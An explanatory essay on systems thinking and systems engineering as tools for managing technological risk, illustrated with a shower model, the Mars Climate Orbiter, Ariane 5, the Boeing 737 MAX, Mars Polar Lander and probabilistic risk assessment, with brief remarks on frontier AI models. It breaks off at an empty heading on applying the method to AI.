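# Systems thinking as a way to manage risk in complex technology, and its limits with advanced AI

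## What systems thinking claims

Systems thinking is a way of explaining and managing outcomes by examining how parts interact as well as what each part does alone. Applied to risk, it holds that a complex technology can do harm even when every component passes its own tests, because the harm may come from how components, operators and organisations interact. The approach took shape in the mid-twentieth century in biology, control engineering and weapons programmes. Engineers now use it on aircraft, power stations and spacecraft, and some researchers argue that companies and governments should manage advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way.

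### The vocabulary, in one shower

A shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head illustrates most of the terms. *To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994) describes a computer model of such a shower. Cold water at 10 degrees Celsius runs at a fixed 15 litres a minute, and the tap adds up to 30 litres a minute of hot water at 70 degrees. The person inside wants 25 degrees. A calculation gives the right setting, 5 litres of hot water a minute, or one-sixth of the maximum, but people in showers look for it by feeling the water and turning the tap. Each new mixture takes about 4 seconds to reach them.

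A system is a set of parts whose interactions produce behaviour that no part has alone, together with a boundary the analyst chooses. The tap, the pipe, the water and the person are a system. Sand scattered on a road is not, because anyone can add or remove sand and still have just sand on a road (Meadows, 2009, *Thinking in Systems*). An interaction is an effect of one part on another. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, tested for an interaction by holding everything else fixed, changing one part, and seeing whether the other part behaved differently.

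The boundary separates what the analyst counts as the system from its surroundings. In their handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise engineers to include the things that designers can at least partly control. For a nuclear power station, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Meadows holds that no single boundary is correct, because the right one depends on the question. Some choices are still better than others, as Ashby showed with a 40-centimetre pendulum. Released at 30 degrees, it reaches 10 degrees after a quarter of a second and 24 degrees on the other side a quarter-second later. Released from rest at 10 degrees, it moves only to 3 degrees in a quarter-second. Because the pendulum can move differently from the same angle, an analyst needs to record its speed as well to predict where it will go next.

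Feedback exists when two parts each affect the other. In the shower, the bather adjusts the tap in response to the water temperature, and the adjustment changes the temperature. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts any departure from the target. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change already under way, as when interest enlarges a savings account and the larger account earns more interest. Delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between the effect and someone noticing it. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes the usual result of delay. The water feels cold, so the bather turns up the hot tap, feels no change, and turns it up further, and too much hot water eventually arrives.

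The swings between hot and cold are an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that nobody can find by examining a single part, such as the pipe or the tap.

### Four claims and what would count against them

Systems thinkers claim that many of the properties people care about most, including safety, belong to the whole system rather than to its parts. Other properties, such as weight, can be found by measuring each part and adding up the results. Leveson and Thomas say that for this kind of part-by-part analysis to work, each part must operate independently and act the same when examined alone as it does in place. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the remaining interactions must be ones that can be studied two at a time and the findings combined. They grant that these conditions held, or nearly held, for the electromechanical equipment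 of earlier decades, and that they still hold for certain properties of modern software-heavy systems. If an engineer showed that the safety of a particular plant met all of the conditions, the claim would be false for that plant, and checking its parts one by one would be enough.

Although Ashby was a founder of the field, he attacked the idea of emergence. He argued that if an investigator knows how each part responds to every input the other parts could give it, and how the parts connect, then the behaviour of the whole follows and nothing new emerges. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, and they form a solid when they mix. This looks like emergence only to someone who knows nothing about either substance except that it is a gas. The objection seems right, and it rules out any version of the claim in which wholes have powers that no knowledge could predict. It does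 not rule out the engineer's version, because Ashby also showed that the same parts, connected differently, make machines that behave differently, and a file of reports on separate parts leaves out the connections. Ashby also conceded that for large systems, getting complete knowledge takes a prohibitive amount of work.

The claim most relevant to accidents is that harm can arise from interactions between parts that all work. Morecroft and colleagues added a second shower to their model that shared its hot water supply with the first. When both bathers react identically, each shower behaves as it would alone. When one bather turns the tap a little further than the other for the same discomfort, the temperatures in both showers swing more and more widely, rising above 35 degrees and falling below 20 within two minutes. This happens even though nothing has broken and both bathers are trying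 to get a steady 25 degrees. Morecroft and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated showers are linked more strongly than domestic plumbing would normally allow.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which a car ferry service in Washington state came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. In a more alarming case, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently no one involved knew that the aircraft's software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was blocking the dummy, so the software fired a live missile.

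One such case proves that harm can occur without a broken part, but not how often it does. If investigators almost always found a broken part, the claim would be true but not very important. A critic can also say that the people who wrote the requirements failed. Leveson and Thomas partly agree, since they blame flaws in the engineering process that produced the designs. But testing the missile or the anti-theft device more thoroughly against its own specification would have found nothing wrong.

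The third claim is that feedback and delay make the effects of an action hard to predict. Meadows describes a car dealer whose stock swings up and down after a small rise in sales, because new cars take time to arrive from the factory. In Meadows's model, the swings get much worse when the dealer tries to react faster by making up shortfalls in two days instead of three, and they die away when the dealer takes six days. Evidence that people routinely foresee such results, or that quicker correction reliably steadies a system, would count against the claim. Some everyday evidence does. Morecroft and colleagues note that most people eventually get a single shower under control, and people expect a cup of coffee to cool to room temperature, which it does through a balancing loop.

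The claim needs a limit, because a page of equations can reproduce the swings that the bather cannot foresee. Feedback and delay mislead someone acting on late and local information, but they do not make a system unpredictable in principle. Models also have limits. Ashby counted twenty separate loops in a system of only four parts, each acting on the other three, and added that knowing the properties of all twenty still does not give complete information about the whole.

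The fourth claim is that people and organisations are part of the system. This is obvious in the shower, where there is no loop without the bather, but less obvious with machinery. Leveson and Thomas relay an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, where a flight simulator has the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the pedals keep breaking only in the simulator. Koglbauer found that pilots press harder there because the software leaves out the slight dip of the nose that a real aircraft makes as it stops. Without that cue, they keep braking. The remedy is to change the software rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

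If the pedals had broken equally often in both places, weak pedals would have been enough to explain the failures, and the pilots could have stayed outside the boundary. In general, the claim fails roughly wherever changing what people know, or what their employers reward, makes no difference to the outcome. Leveson and Thomas extend the claim far beyond the cockpit, counting regulation, insurance, the courts and workplace culture among the means of controlling safety. The pedal example is a persuasive diagnosis of one small problem, but it can't support all of that without evidence about whether organisations shape accidents in the same traceable way.

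None of the four claims makes ordinary analysis obsolete. Meadows calls ordinary analysis and systems thinking complementary, like a microscope and a telescope. In *Demystifying systems thinking*, the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership warns that people devalue the idea when they present it as a solution for every challenge.

### Thinking, engineering and safety

Systems thinking, systems engineering and system safety are easy to confuse. Systems thinking is a way of explaining how a system behaves, such as why the bather's water swings between hot and cold. Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, dividing, integrating and testing a large technical project as a whole. For a block of flats, systems engineers would set the boiler's capacity and the length of the pipes, divide the work among contractors, and test all the showers together before anyone moved in. System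 safety is a way of preventing unwanted outcomes, called losses, such as a burn. A hazard is a state of the system, such as scalding water at the shower head, that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. A safety engineer starts from the burn and works back to whatever could let the scalding water through, including a confused bather. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control, is part of system safety and is based on systems thinking.

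An organisation can have one of these without the others. A project team may document every interface and deliver on time and within budget without ever asking what happens when two people shower at once.

### Where the ideas came from

One source of systems thinking was biology. In *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy (1968) dates to 1940 his theory of the organism as an open system, one that exchanges material with its surroundings. He was struck that the same differential equations describe the flow of liquids, of heat and of electric current in a wire, a fact that physicists took for granted. *Beginnings of General System Theory* quotes his remark that hardly anyone had considered what this might open up outside physics. In *An Outline of General System Theory*, written for philosophers of science, von Bertalanffy (1950) proposed that some principles apply to systems in general, and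 that this explains why laws of the same form turn up in unrelated fields. The idea is attractive but easy to misuse. Physicists know that heat and current share an equation because they measured both, and a lesson from one kind of system needs the same checking before anyone applies it to another.

Control engineering was another source. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, treated control and communication in animals and machines as one subject. He formed the name from the Greek for "steersman", partly in recognition of James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the devices that hold an engine's speed steady. In the same passage, reproduced in documenta's *Cybernetics or Control and Communication in the Animal and Machine*, he counts ships' steering engines among the earliest feedback mechanisms. Ashby, who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, came to the subject from medicine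 and hoped the theory would help doctors restore normal function to patients of "fearful complexity". His law of requisite variety, that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter, has outlasted most of the rest of the theory.

Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied the idea of feedback to business. *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) treats his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as the founding work of system dynamics, the practice of simulating stocks, flows and feedback loops over time. An article adapted from a 1989 speech by Forrester links the method to the engineering behind radar, aircraft simulators and defence systems. Meadows trained in this school, and her car dealer example is typical of it.

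Leveson and Thomas trace the first engineering uses of systems theory to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The space programme drew on the same experience. Samuel Phillips, who had directed the Minuteman missile programme, brought its management methods to Apollo when he moved to NASA in 1964.

### Frontier models and agents

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the leading models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. The network takes in text, and often images, and produces a continuation. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. The software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or an email account, returns the results to the model, and repeats the cycle until the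 task ends, so the agent works in a feedback loop with whatever its tools can reach. Engineers write the training program, choose the data and decide what the training rewards, but they do not write the rules by which the model answers a particular question. The training program produces the model's behaviour by adjusting the values a little at a time, over a vast number of examples and practice tasks, until the outputs score well. When an ordinary program does something wrong, an engineer can search the code for the instruction responsible. A trained model has no such instruction to find, and its developers learn much of what it will do by running it.

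## How systems engineering manages a large programme

The hot water supply for a new block of flats is a small project, but it can pass through every step of systems engineering.

### From a need to a working system

The work starts with stakeholders, meaning anyone who will use, pay for, maintain or be affected by the product. Residents want a comfortable shower at any hour, the landlord wants low fuel bills, and the plumber wants to be able to reach the valves. These needs are vague and partly conflict, so engineers turn them into requirements, which are statements precise enough to test. One requirement might be that the water at each shower head stays within 2 degrees of the temperature the resident chose, even when every shower in the building is running.

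Engineers then divide the system into subsystems and give each one a share of the requirement. If the boiler and the mixing valves are each allowed to add 1 degree of error, two teams can work on them separately, as long as they agree on what passes between their parts. An interface is where two parts meet, and an interface control document records what crosses it, such as the pressure, the flow and the units of every number. When the teams settle on a design, they freeze it as a baseline. After that, anyone who wants a change must ask a board, which checks who else the change would affect.

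Integration means joining the parts in stages and testing at each stage. The engineers might connect the boiler to the pump, then to one flat, then to a whole floor. If a fault first appears when they connect the whole floor, it probably comes from something they just added.

Verification checks whether the builders met the specification. For example, an engineer turns on every shower and reads the thermometers. Validation checks whether the product meets the need. Residents move in for a week, and they may report that the water temperature is steady but the water takes two minutes to arrive. The system would then fail validation despite passing verification, because nobody had thought to specify a maximum wait.

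Engineers often draw the sequence as a V. The left side runs down from needs to individual parts, and the right side runs up from tested parts to the finished system. Each level of specification on the left defines the tests for the same level on the right. Real projects also return to earlier steps, because tests often expose a bad requirement.

### Why interfaces take so much of the work

The number of possible interfaces grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible interfaces. Ten parts have 45 and a hundred parts have 4,950.

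Most of those pairs never interact, and good designers try to prevent them from doing so. Suppose they group a hundred parts into ten subsystems of ten that can affect each other only through agreed interfaces. There are 45 pairs of parts inside each subsystem and 45 pairs of subsystems, or 495 pairs in total, a tenth of the original number. This reduction holds only if the designers are right about which parts can affect each other. The formula also leaves out effects that need three parts at once, and a hundred parts have 161,700 possible trios.

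### Mismatched units on Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on 23 September 1999 after two teams used different units. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing pushed it slightly off course, so a program on the ground calculated the push for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the interface specification required newton-seconds but the program supplied pound-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

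The interface document was correct, so verification should have caught the error. An end-to-end test would have fed in a known thruster firing and compared the navigators' result with the right answer. NASA's board found no evidence that anyone had run such a test on this software.

An interaction the navigators did not know about made the error worse. The orbiter's solar array was lopsided, and the pressure of sunlight on it kept speeding up the wheels. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but later decided the flip was unnecessary. They did not tell the navigators, who saw the thrusters fire 10 to 14 times more often than they expected.

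The navigators began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that the figures looked wrong, but they pursued the problem by email instead of filing a formal report. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on its first approach, and it needed to pass at least 80 kilometres above the planet to survive. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres in the final week and to 110 in the final hour. With the units corrected, the figure was 57. In an early public statement, which SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reproduces, NASA blamed the error itself less than the failure of its systems engineering and checks to detect it.

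### Reused software on Ariane 5

The specification for Ariane 5, a European rocket, was incomplete. The rocket broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The ESA and CNES inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a guidance unit whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit's sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. It had no use on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

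Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The navigation unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

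The engineers had known that seven variables could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed, one of the three, on Ariane 4.

The partners should have found the error when they wrote the requirements. They agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit on that trajectory. Verification against the specification therefore could not reveal that the unit was unfit for the flight.

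Integration testing was another chance to find the fault. Engineers simulated many complete flights with real equipment, except for the guidance units, which they replaced with a software model. They had planned to include the real units but changed their minds in 1992, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests and partly because the simulated signals could not match the units' precision. ESA and CNES's board called these arguments technically valid but still thought the decision risky, because a system test should check the whole system for its particular use. After the accident, investigators ran the software on the ground with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

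### Scattered assumptions on the Boeing 737 MAX

The untested assumptions in the Boeing 737 MAX concerned a sensor, a piece of software and the pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false high reading. This triggered MCAS, software that Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

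Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it with a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. A false reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the tests left out much of what the pilots on the two flights had to deal with.

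Some evidence against the assumption already existed. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives committee, 2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

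Boeing should have caught this error during validation. It could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, failed one sensor, and let all the resulting alarms go off. Boeing could also have caught the error earlier, in the process for approving changes. A fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the tail was a good reason to re-examine every assumption that other teams had made about MCAS.

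### Evidence that the discipline pays

Surveys of many projects are a better guide than accident reports to whether systems engineering is worth its cost, because accident reports leave out projects that skipped the same steps without having an accident. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) analysed 148 projects for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, in collaboration with the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) and a professional society of engineers. Most were US defence projects, and the median contract was worth $50.5 million.

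Respondents answered 82 questions about whether their project had certain products of systems engineering, such as interface descriptions and verification procedures, and how good those products were. Elm and Goldenson turned the answers into a systems engineering score, and combined results on cost, schedule and technical requirements into a performance score. They then divided the projects into three roughly equal bands on each score. The table gives the share of projects in the top performance band.

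| Projects | Least systems engineering | Middle | Most systems engineering | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 148 | 15% | 24% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Less challenging (73) | 23% | 23% | 52% | 0.34 |
| More challenging (75) | 8% | 26% | 62% | 0.62 |

Gamma measures how well two rankings agree. Among pairs of projects that fall in different bands on both measures, gamma is the share in which the project with more systems engineering performed better, minus the share in which it performed worse. A gamma of 0.49 means that the project with more systems engineering did better in about three-quarters of those pairs.

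This association is strong, but it could have arisen without systems engineering causing better results. A well-run company may produce both good documents and good results. Causation may also run the other way, since a project that is already late and over budget has less time for paperwork. The same respondents usually supplied both sets of answers, so someone pleased with a project could have rated everything about it favourably. Elm and Goldenson argue that bias in the sample does not matter if it is consistent across projects, but this kind of bias would not be consistent. The median project in their sample reportedly did better than planned, which is unusual for large projects.

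Some other results also suggest caution. Companies in the survey with a separate systems engineering department scored higher on the documents but performed about the same as companies that spread the work around. In a similar survey of 46 projects in 2007, the overall gamma was only 0.32. Better project monitoring was associated with slightly worse performance in 2007 (−0.13, which could easily be chance) and with clearly better performance in 2012 (0.38).

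Eric Honour, a systems engineering consultant, studied how much a programme should spend on systems engineering. *Value of Systems Engineering* (Honour, 2004) reviewed seven earlier studies and recommended a government study to replace their scattered data. *Systems engineering return on investment* (Honour, 2013) found that the best level for a median programme was 14.4% of total cost. According to a guide from IfSE, the British professional body for systems engineers, the 2013 analysis covered 90 high-value projects. Projects that spent 1% on systems engineering overspent by 53% on average, and each extra pound spent on it would have saved about £7. Projects that spent 7%, the average level, overspent by 15%, and each extra pound would have saved about £3.50. Above the optimum, extra systems engineering cost more than it saved.

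These savings are estimated from a curve fitted across different projects, not from an experiment that changed a project's spending and measured its overrun. Elm and Goldenson's data also seem to conflict with the curve, because they found no relationship between performance and the share of engineering effort spent on systems engineering. The two results may be compatible, since the median share in their survey was 15%, and a straight line fitted to data on both sides of a peak comes out flat. This is only a possible explanation, because they measured systems engineering as a share of one-off engineering work, while Honour measured it as a share of total programme cost.

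Two other datasets support Honour's findings. *The ROI of systems engineering* covers 161 software projects and adjusts for other factors that affect cost. The cost difference between projects with minimal and very thorough work on architecture and risk was 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones, as one would expect if interfaces multiply with size. *Quantification of the Value of Systems Engineering* (Davies, 2013) presents figures from NASA's Werner Gruhl on 32 of the agency's programmes. Programmes that spent more on early definition still had overruns, but smaller ones, and this relationship accounts for about half of the variation in overruns between programmes.

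Properly separating cause from correlation would require randomly assigning similar projects to more or less systems engineering, and no one is likely to pay for that on $50 million contracts. Several datasets show the same association, and it is strongest on hard projects, where systems engineering should in theory help most. Part of the effect seems likely to be real, but the estimate of a sevenfold return is probably too precise and may well be too high.

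Cost and schedule are also different from safety. Honour (2011), in *Systems Engineering Return on Investment*, included technical quality among the measures of success and concluded that more systems engineering was associated with better programmes but not with better systems. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use systems engineering to control risk.

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. The average cost overrun was 53% for defence projects, 60% for aerospace and 120% for nuclear power, but 1% for solar power. Systems engineering developed in defence and aerospace, so it clearly does not guarantee that a project will run to plan. These figures don't show that it fails, since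 no one knows how large the overruns would have been without it.

Flyvbjerg puts much of the blame on optimistic or deliberately low estimates, which planners make before most of the engineering begins. A passage quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Quantifying the Effectiveness of SE* (2013) also describes managers' assumptions about requirements and technology as consistently too optimistic, but attributes the problem largely to a lack of systems engineering before development starts. Both could be right, because early analysis helps only if the people approving the budget are willing to accept its findings. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute solar power's record to builders repeating one simple module many times. In terms of the earlier formula, a solar farm has a huge number of parts but very few kinds of interface.

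### What the method takes for granted

The sequence depends on four assumptions. One is that people can write down what they need before they have the product. This assumption failed in a small way for the residents who waited two minutes for hot water, and validation exists largely because engineers expect such failures. But if engineers discover a missing need late, they may have to rebuild much of the system to meet it.

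The method also assumes that engineers can specify each part, including the conditions under which it works. The specification for Ariane 5's guidance unit did not state the unit's limit on horizontal speed. ESA and CNES's board recommended that engineers identify and check every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. This is laborious but possible for software that people wrote line by line. It is much harder for a trained AI model, because its developers did not write the rules it follows.

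Tests must also reflect real use. Engineers can never test every situation, so they choose a sample and rely on the system behaving similarly in the situations between those they tested. Boeing's simulator sessions covered the tail's movement but not the alarms that would come with it, so they were a poor sample of real emergencies.

Finally, the method assumes that a design can stay frozen long enough for its test results to remain valid. A verification report describes one version of a product, used in one setting. When either changes, engineers have to decide which tests to repeat, and a change of setting is easy to overlook because the product looks the same. For example, the software that destroyed Ariane 5 had worked on every flight of Ariane 4.

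## Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Engineers call a part reliable if it is likely to perform its specified function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Ariane 5's guidance unit shut down as specified, so it was reliable, but it was not safe because the shutdown destroyed the rocket.

A device can also be safe without being reliable. Suppose a landlord fits each shower with a valve that always cuts off the water before it can scald anyone, but also cuts it off for no reason about twice a week. The valve is unreliable, but nobody gets burned, and the residents can do without water for ten minutes. In a laboratory's emergency shower the same valve would be dangerous, because someone with acid in their eyes needs the water to keep running. Whether a failure is safe depends on what the rest of the system can do without.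 A rocket in flight, for example, cannot do without guidance.

### The touchdown sensors on Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after it lost Mars Climate Orbiter. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the lander's engines probably shut down 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a landing. The sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the software stored it as a landing. At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensors, found the stored false landing signal and cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4.

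Engineers knew about the false signal. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but the software specification omitted this. Under another requirement, the software had to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload constant. JPL's investigators say the programmers did not implement the software properly. That is true by the requirements for the whole spacecraft, but testing the software against its own specification would not have exposed the error.

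At 40 metres, the software ignored any sensor that was already signalling a landing. Engineers had successfully tested this protection with a sensor jammed on, so a jammed sensor would have been harmless. The lander was probably destroyed because a healthy sensor had given a false signal that ended about a minute before the check, which the sensor therefore passed.

JPL's engineers and their contractor missed several chances to find the problem. A test of the legs in June 1997 showed the false signal two weeks before a review of the code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. In June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. An engineer testing the next lander found the problem after pressing a touchdown button too early, releasing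 it, and seeing the software cut the engines anyway.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators could not rule out six other plausible causes, but the evidence for this one is strong. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in Mars-like cold, and both times the false signals lasted long enough to have stopped the engines.

### Finding the failures of parts

Reliable parts still matter, especially in a machine that needs all of them. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time, the chance that they all work is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For the machine to work 99% of the time, engineers would have to cut each part's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

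Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for deciding which parts of a system need attention, working up from the parts to the whole. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The analysts list each component and its function, ask how it could fail, and trace the cause and effect of each failure. They then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure and the chance of detecting its cause, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. The table shows three possible entries, with made-up scores in which 5 is always the worst.

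| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake software | Brakes for no reason | Car behind crashes into this one | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Radar | Misses the car ahead | No warning and no braking | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Warning light | Stays dark | Driver gets no alert | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

An engineer would start with the unwanted braking. The priority numbers are only a rough guide, because the scores compress large differences. On Sulaman and colleagues' likelihood scale, 1 means 0.01% and 5 means 50%, so a failure that is 5,000 times as likely scores only five times as high. Their detection scale, as printed, also gives the highest score to causes that are easy to detect. This reverses the usual practice and would move the faults most likely to escape notice down the list.

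FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it can miss accidents that need two failures together. Fault tree analysis can include such combinations because it works down from an accident to everything that could produce it. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for Finland's nuclear safety programme, gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The accident at the top of the tree is a water shortage, which happens only if both pumps fail. Each pump fails if any one of four faults occurs. The analyst then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the accident. Each set contains one fault from each pump, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 sets.

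Suppose each fault has a 1% chance of occurring. Each pump then fails about 4% of the time and, if the faults are independent, both fail together about 0.16% of the time. Now suppose one of each pump's four faults is a loss of electricity, and both pumps use the same supply. A power cut alone can now cause a water shortage. The number of minimal cut sets falls from 16 to 10, but the chance of a shortage rises to about 1.1%, seven times what it was.

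### Safeguards that fail together

Defence in depth means putting several safeguards between a hazard and a loss, so that no single failure causes harm. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Safeguards often share a weakness, so one event can disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a fifth of those failures, or 2%, come from something that disables all three, such as a flood. The remaining failures, 8% for each safeguard, coincide only about 0.05% of the time. All three therefore fail together about 2% of the time, some twenty times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent.

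Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would cut the chance that all of them fail only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the shared portion of the failures, without adding any safeguards, would cut it to about 1.1%. Ariane 5 was an extreme case of a shared weakness, because its backup guidance unit ran the same software as the main one.

Extra parts can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Mars Polar Lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching down or it might tip over, so its designers let a signal from any one of its three legs trigger the shutdown. This made the lander less likely to miss the touchdown, but it also meant that a false signal from any leg could stop the engines too early. In the later tests, three of the six leg deployments produced a false signal that would have stopped the engines. If each leg had an independent one-in-two chance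 of producing one, the chance of an early shutdown would be seven in eight. Requiring signals from two legs would have lowered that to one in two, but raised the risk of tipping over.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and its record

Probabilistic risk assessment combines these methods to estimate the risk of a whole system. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and map what follows if each safeguard works or fails. They use fault trees to estimate the probability of each failure, then combine the frequency of each path with the harm it leads to.

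Engineers need such calculations because some risks are too small to measure directly. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers have to calculate the risk from things they can measure.

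The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. The team put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group appointed by the commission said it could not tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when US power reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. An accident so early suggests that the estimate was too low, but doesn't disprove it.

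Rasmussen's study did better at identifying the main sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators made the accident worse by reducing the emergency cooling.

Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

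NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. The record therefore fits the engineers' estimate and all but rules out the managers'. It is little evidence against probabilistic risk assessment, because NASA had mostly avoided using it on the Shuttle as a whole.

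*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used its mature model of the Shuttle to estimate the risk of earlier flights. According to a news report on collectSPACE, the analysts put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the loss of Challenger. If so, even the engineers had been about ten times too optimistic about the early flights. At those rates, NASA would have lost an average of 2.6 Shuttles in 25 flights, and it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about one in four, so the flights neither confirm nor refute the new estimates.

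Defenders of these models say the models can rank weaknesses correctly even when the totals are wrong. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA used its model to identify the largest contributors to risk, so that managers could decide how to reduce it. The argument is sound if the errors are fairly even. Analysts who underestimate the probability of every failure by a factor of ten will still rank the failures in the right order.

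The defence fails when analysts badly misjudge one item or leave it out. More than 50 senior JPL experts worked on a fault tree for Mars Polar Lander's descent and landing, and finished their report two days before the lander reached Mars. They listed as a possible failure the premature touchdown signal that probably caused the lander's loss, but they had no concerns about it because of the contractor's account of the software and its testing.

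### Applying the method to AI

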